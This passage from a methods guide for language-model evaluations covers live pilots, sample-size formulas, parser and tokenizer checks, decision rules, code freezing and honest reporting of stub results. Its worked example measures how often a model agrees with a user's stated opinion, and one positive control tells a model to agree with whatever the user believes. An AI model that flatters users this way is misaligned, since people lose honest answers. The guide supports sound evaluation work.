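Some apparent variation between prompts comes from answers in an unexpected form. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the answers. Messing excluded that prompt. If the code had marked the cut-off answers wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

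### Running a live pilot

A *live pilot*, a small run with the real models before the full evaluation, is the cheapest way to discover forms like these. Its size depends on how rare a form the researcher wants to catch. If a form occurs in a share π of answers, n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. To see it at least once with probability γ, the researcher needs:

n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − π)

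*Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey from Palestine, used this formula to plan the pilot of its questionnaire, and credits it to Viechtbauer and colleagues. For a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of respondents, the formula gives a sample of 59 respondents. For the same chance of seeing a form that occurs in 3% of answers, it gives 99 answers, and for a form that occurs in 1%, it gives 299.

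In the worked example, 3% of a cell is six replies. If the parser counted six of Model A's 70 agreements after the opinion as "no", the measured effect would fall from 15 points to 12, so a form this common is worth finding. The form may occur in only one cell, so the pilot needs 99 answers from each of the four cells, 396 in total. A 100-answer pilot with 25 from each cell would find it only 53% of the time.

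The formula treats answers as independent, so the pilot should cover as many questions as possible. Suppose one of the 40 questions makes a model refuse in every wording. A sample of 20 questions in all five wordings has a 50% chance of including that question, while a sample of all 40 questions in two or three wordings each is certain to include it. Using more than one wording per question also lets the researcher estimate how strongly answers to the same question are correlated.

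Somebody then has to read the answers. At 80 an hour, 396 answers take about five hours. The reader should label each answer according to the protocol before seeing the pipeline's label. Comparing the two labels reveals parsing errors, and the reader's labels can also help estimate how often a judge model is wrong. The researcher adds each new form of answer to the corpus before fixing the parsing code.

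The pilot should also include a real positive control, as Xu and colleagues' study did. In the worked example, the researcher could instruct Model A to agree with whatever the user believes. Its agreement rate after the user states an opinion should then be close to 100%. If the rate stays near its ordinary level, the instructions may not be reaching the model, or the scorer may be missing real agreements.

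A live run also tests the model itself, which the stub had replaced. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a program meant to sort patients' Kinyarwanda messages by urgency. Bayizere once loaded the model without its tokenizer, the component that turns text into units the model can process. No error message appeared, but every word became the same unknown unit, and the model returned its default answer with normal-looking probabilities. Bayizere noticed only because the results contradicted an earlier measurement. The code now checks the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary and the share of unknown units whenever it tests the model.

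The pilot is too small to estimate the effect. With 99 items in each condition, Model A's interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the estimate even if all the answers were independent. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends choosing a pilot's size to suit its stated purpose, and mentions a common rule of 12 participants per group, which is meant for estimating variance. A pilot of 12 answers would have a 69% chance of missing an answer form that occurs 3% of the time.

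The pilot answers have influenced the code, so the safest choice is to leave them out of the final results, as the Palestinian survey did. *A tutorial on pilot studies* permits combining pilot and main data, but recommends planning this beforehand and describing it in the protocol. Otherwise a researcher could decide to include the pilot answers after seeing that they strengthen the result.

### Deciding whether to proceed, repair or stop

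The researcher should write down the criteria before the pilot, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss a problem as too small to matter. The thresholds in this table are examples for the worked evaluation.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The planted corpus gives the expected output, the parser reads at least 98 of 99 real answers in every cell, and there are no new forms | Proceed |
| A new form appears, or the parser fails on more than one answer in a cell | Repair the code, extend and rerun the corpus, and collect 99 new answers per cell |
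| Two readers code more than 5% of answers differently | Amend the protocol, then recode |
| The positive control stays near the ordinary rate | Repair; trace one prompt and its answer through the pipeline |
| The expected interval is too wide to support the claim | Add questions or opinion sentences; stop if they cost too much |
| The models seem to guess even when asked neutrally | Stop and write new questions |

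After repairing the code, the researcher needs new answers to test it on, because the code has been fitted to the old ones. The table leaves out the size of the effect in the pilot because a researcher who proceeds only when the pilot looks promising will abandon real effects that happened to look small, and will publish inflated effects if the results include the pilot data.

The fifth row can rule out an evaluation before the expensive run. With the partly clustered corpus, detecting a 15-point effect with 80% power takes about 70 questions. If the effect also varies between opinion sentences with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the evaluation uses only one sentence, it takes about 155. Above a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, no number of questions gives 80% power with one opinion sentence, so the researcher has to use several or make a narrower claim.

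Bayizere's program has a rule like this for its test set of 17,942 messages, which a generator produced from nine sentences by varying the greeting, the timing and the closing line. The rule counts different sentences instead of messages, and it requires 710 of them to confirm an accuracy above 82% when the true accuracy is 86%. Because the set has only nine, the program doesn't report a result.

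A rule with only one condition can approve a useless model. Bayizere originally accepted any model that recognised at least 95% of critical cases. One model passed with 97.5% because it labelled nearly all urgent messages (7,633 of 7,793) as critical too. The rule rejected a better model that could tell the classes apart.

Once the pilot passes, the researcher freezes the code and the decision rules. LMU-OSC suggests including the exact analysis code in the preregistration so that reviewers can verify that the researcher followed the plan. For an evaluation, the researcher should also freeze the prompts, model versions, settings and corpus.

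Frozen code can still be repaired, but the repairs are visible. During Xu and colleagues' test on the Atari model, two integrity checks stopped the run before it had generated any test data with a real effect. One stopped it because two log fields had the same name, and the other because its own tolerance was smaller than ordinary rounding error. For each fault, they published a dated note with the fix before resuming with the same random seeds. All the data they had to regenerate matched the earlier copies exactly.

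The researcher should rerun the planted corpus after every change, including a software library update or a small prompt edit. With a stub, this requires no model calls. A correct change can still break something else. When Bayizere reformatted one table in the paper, the table-checking script no longer recognised it, reported that the table had no columns and counted this as a pass.

### Reporting synthetic results

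The result of a planted-effect test belongs in the methods section. For the worked example, it could read, "On 800 scripted replies with planted effects of 15 and 0 points, the pipeline returned 15.0 and 0.0." A results table that gives Model A an agreement rate of 35% would be false, because nobody has run Model A. Naming the scripted models Stub A and Stub B in every file and chart makes this mistake less likely, especially when somebody copies a chart into a presentation without its caption.

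The size of the corpus can mislead in the same way as Bayizere's 17,942 messages. If 20 templates produced most of the 800 replies, the parser's pass covers only 20 sentence forms and a few handwritten cases, so the report should give the number of sentence forms as well as the number of replies. Bayizere states the number of different sentences next to every figure.

Readers also need the specification, which lists the planted rates, the assignment of answers to items, the coding rules and the variation assumed in the simulation. With the specification, corpus, key and random seeds, other people can repeat the test and see what it left out. For example, Xu and colleagues' description of their simulated data lets a reader see that no check combined many cells with an imperfect model. The report should also list the injected faults that the test missed and every change made after the code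 was frozen, each with its date. Xu and colleagues even corrected their own registration, which had said that their choice of repair followed the rule they had set in advance.

*KinyaMed* consists almost entirely of results about a pipeline. Bayizere wrote the instruments and tested them on synthetic inputs before the intended corpus existed. That corpus requires at least 3,000 sentences in each language, but the generator had only 165 in Kinyarwanda. The generator had already met the project's original target of a million examples in 130 seconds, which showed that the number of examples was the wrong measure.

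The paper contains figures about models, such as the 97.5% of critical cases recognised, but Bayizere presents the 97.5% as evidence of a faulty acceptance rule and offers no figure as evidence of a model's quality. If the script that produced a number no longer exists, Bayizere either leaves the number out or marks it "NOT REPRODUCIBLE".
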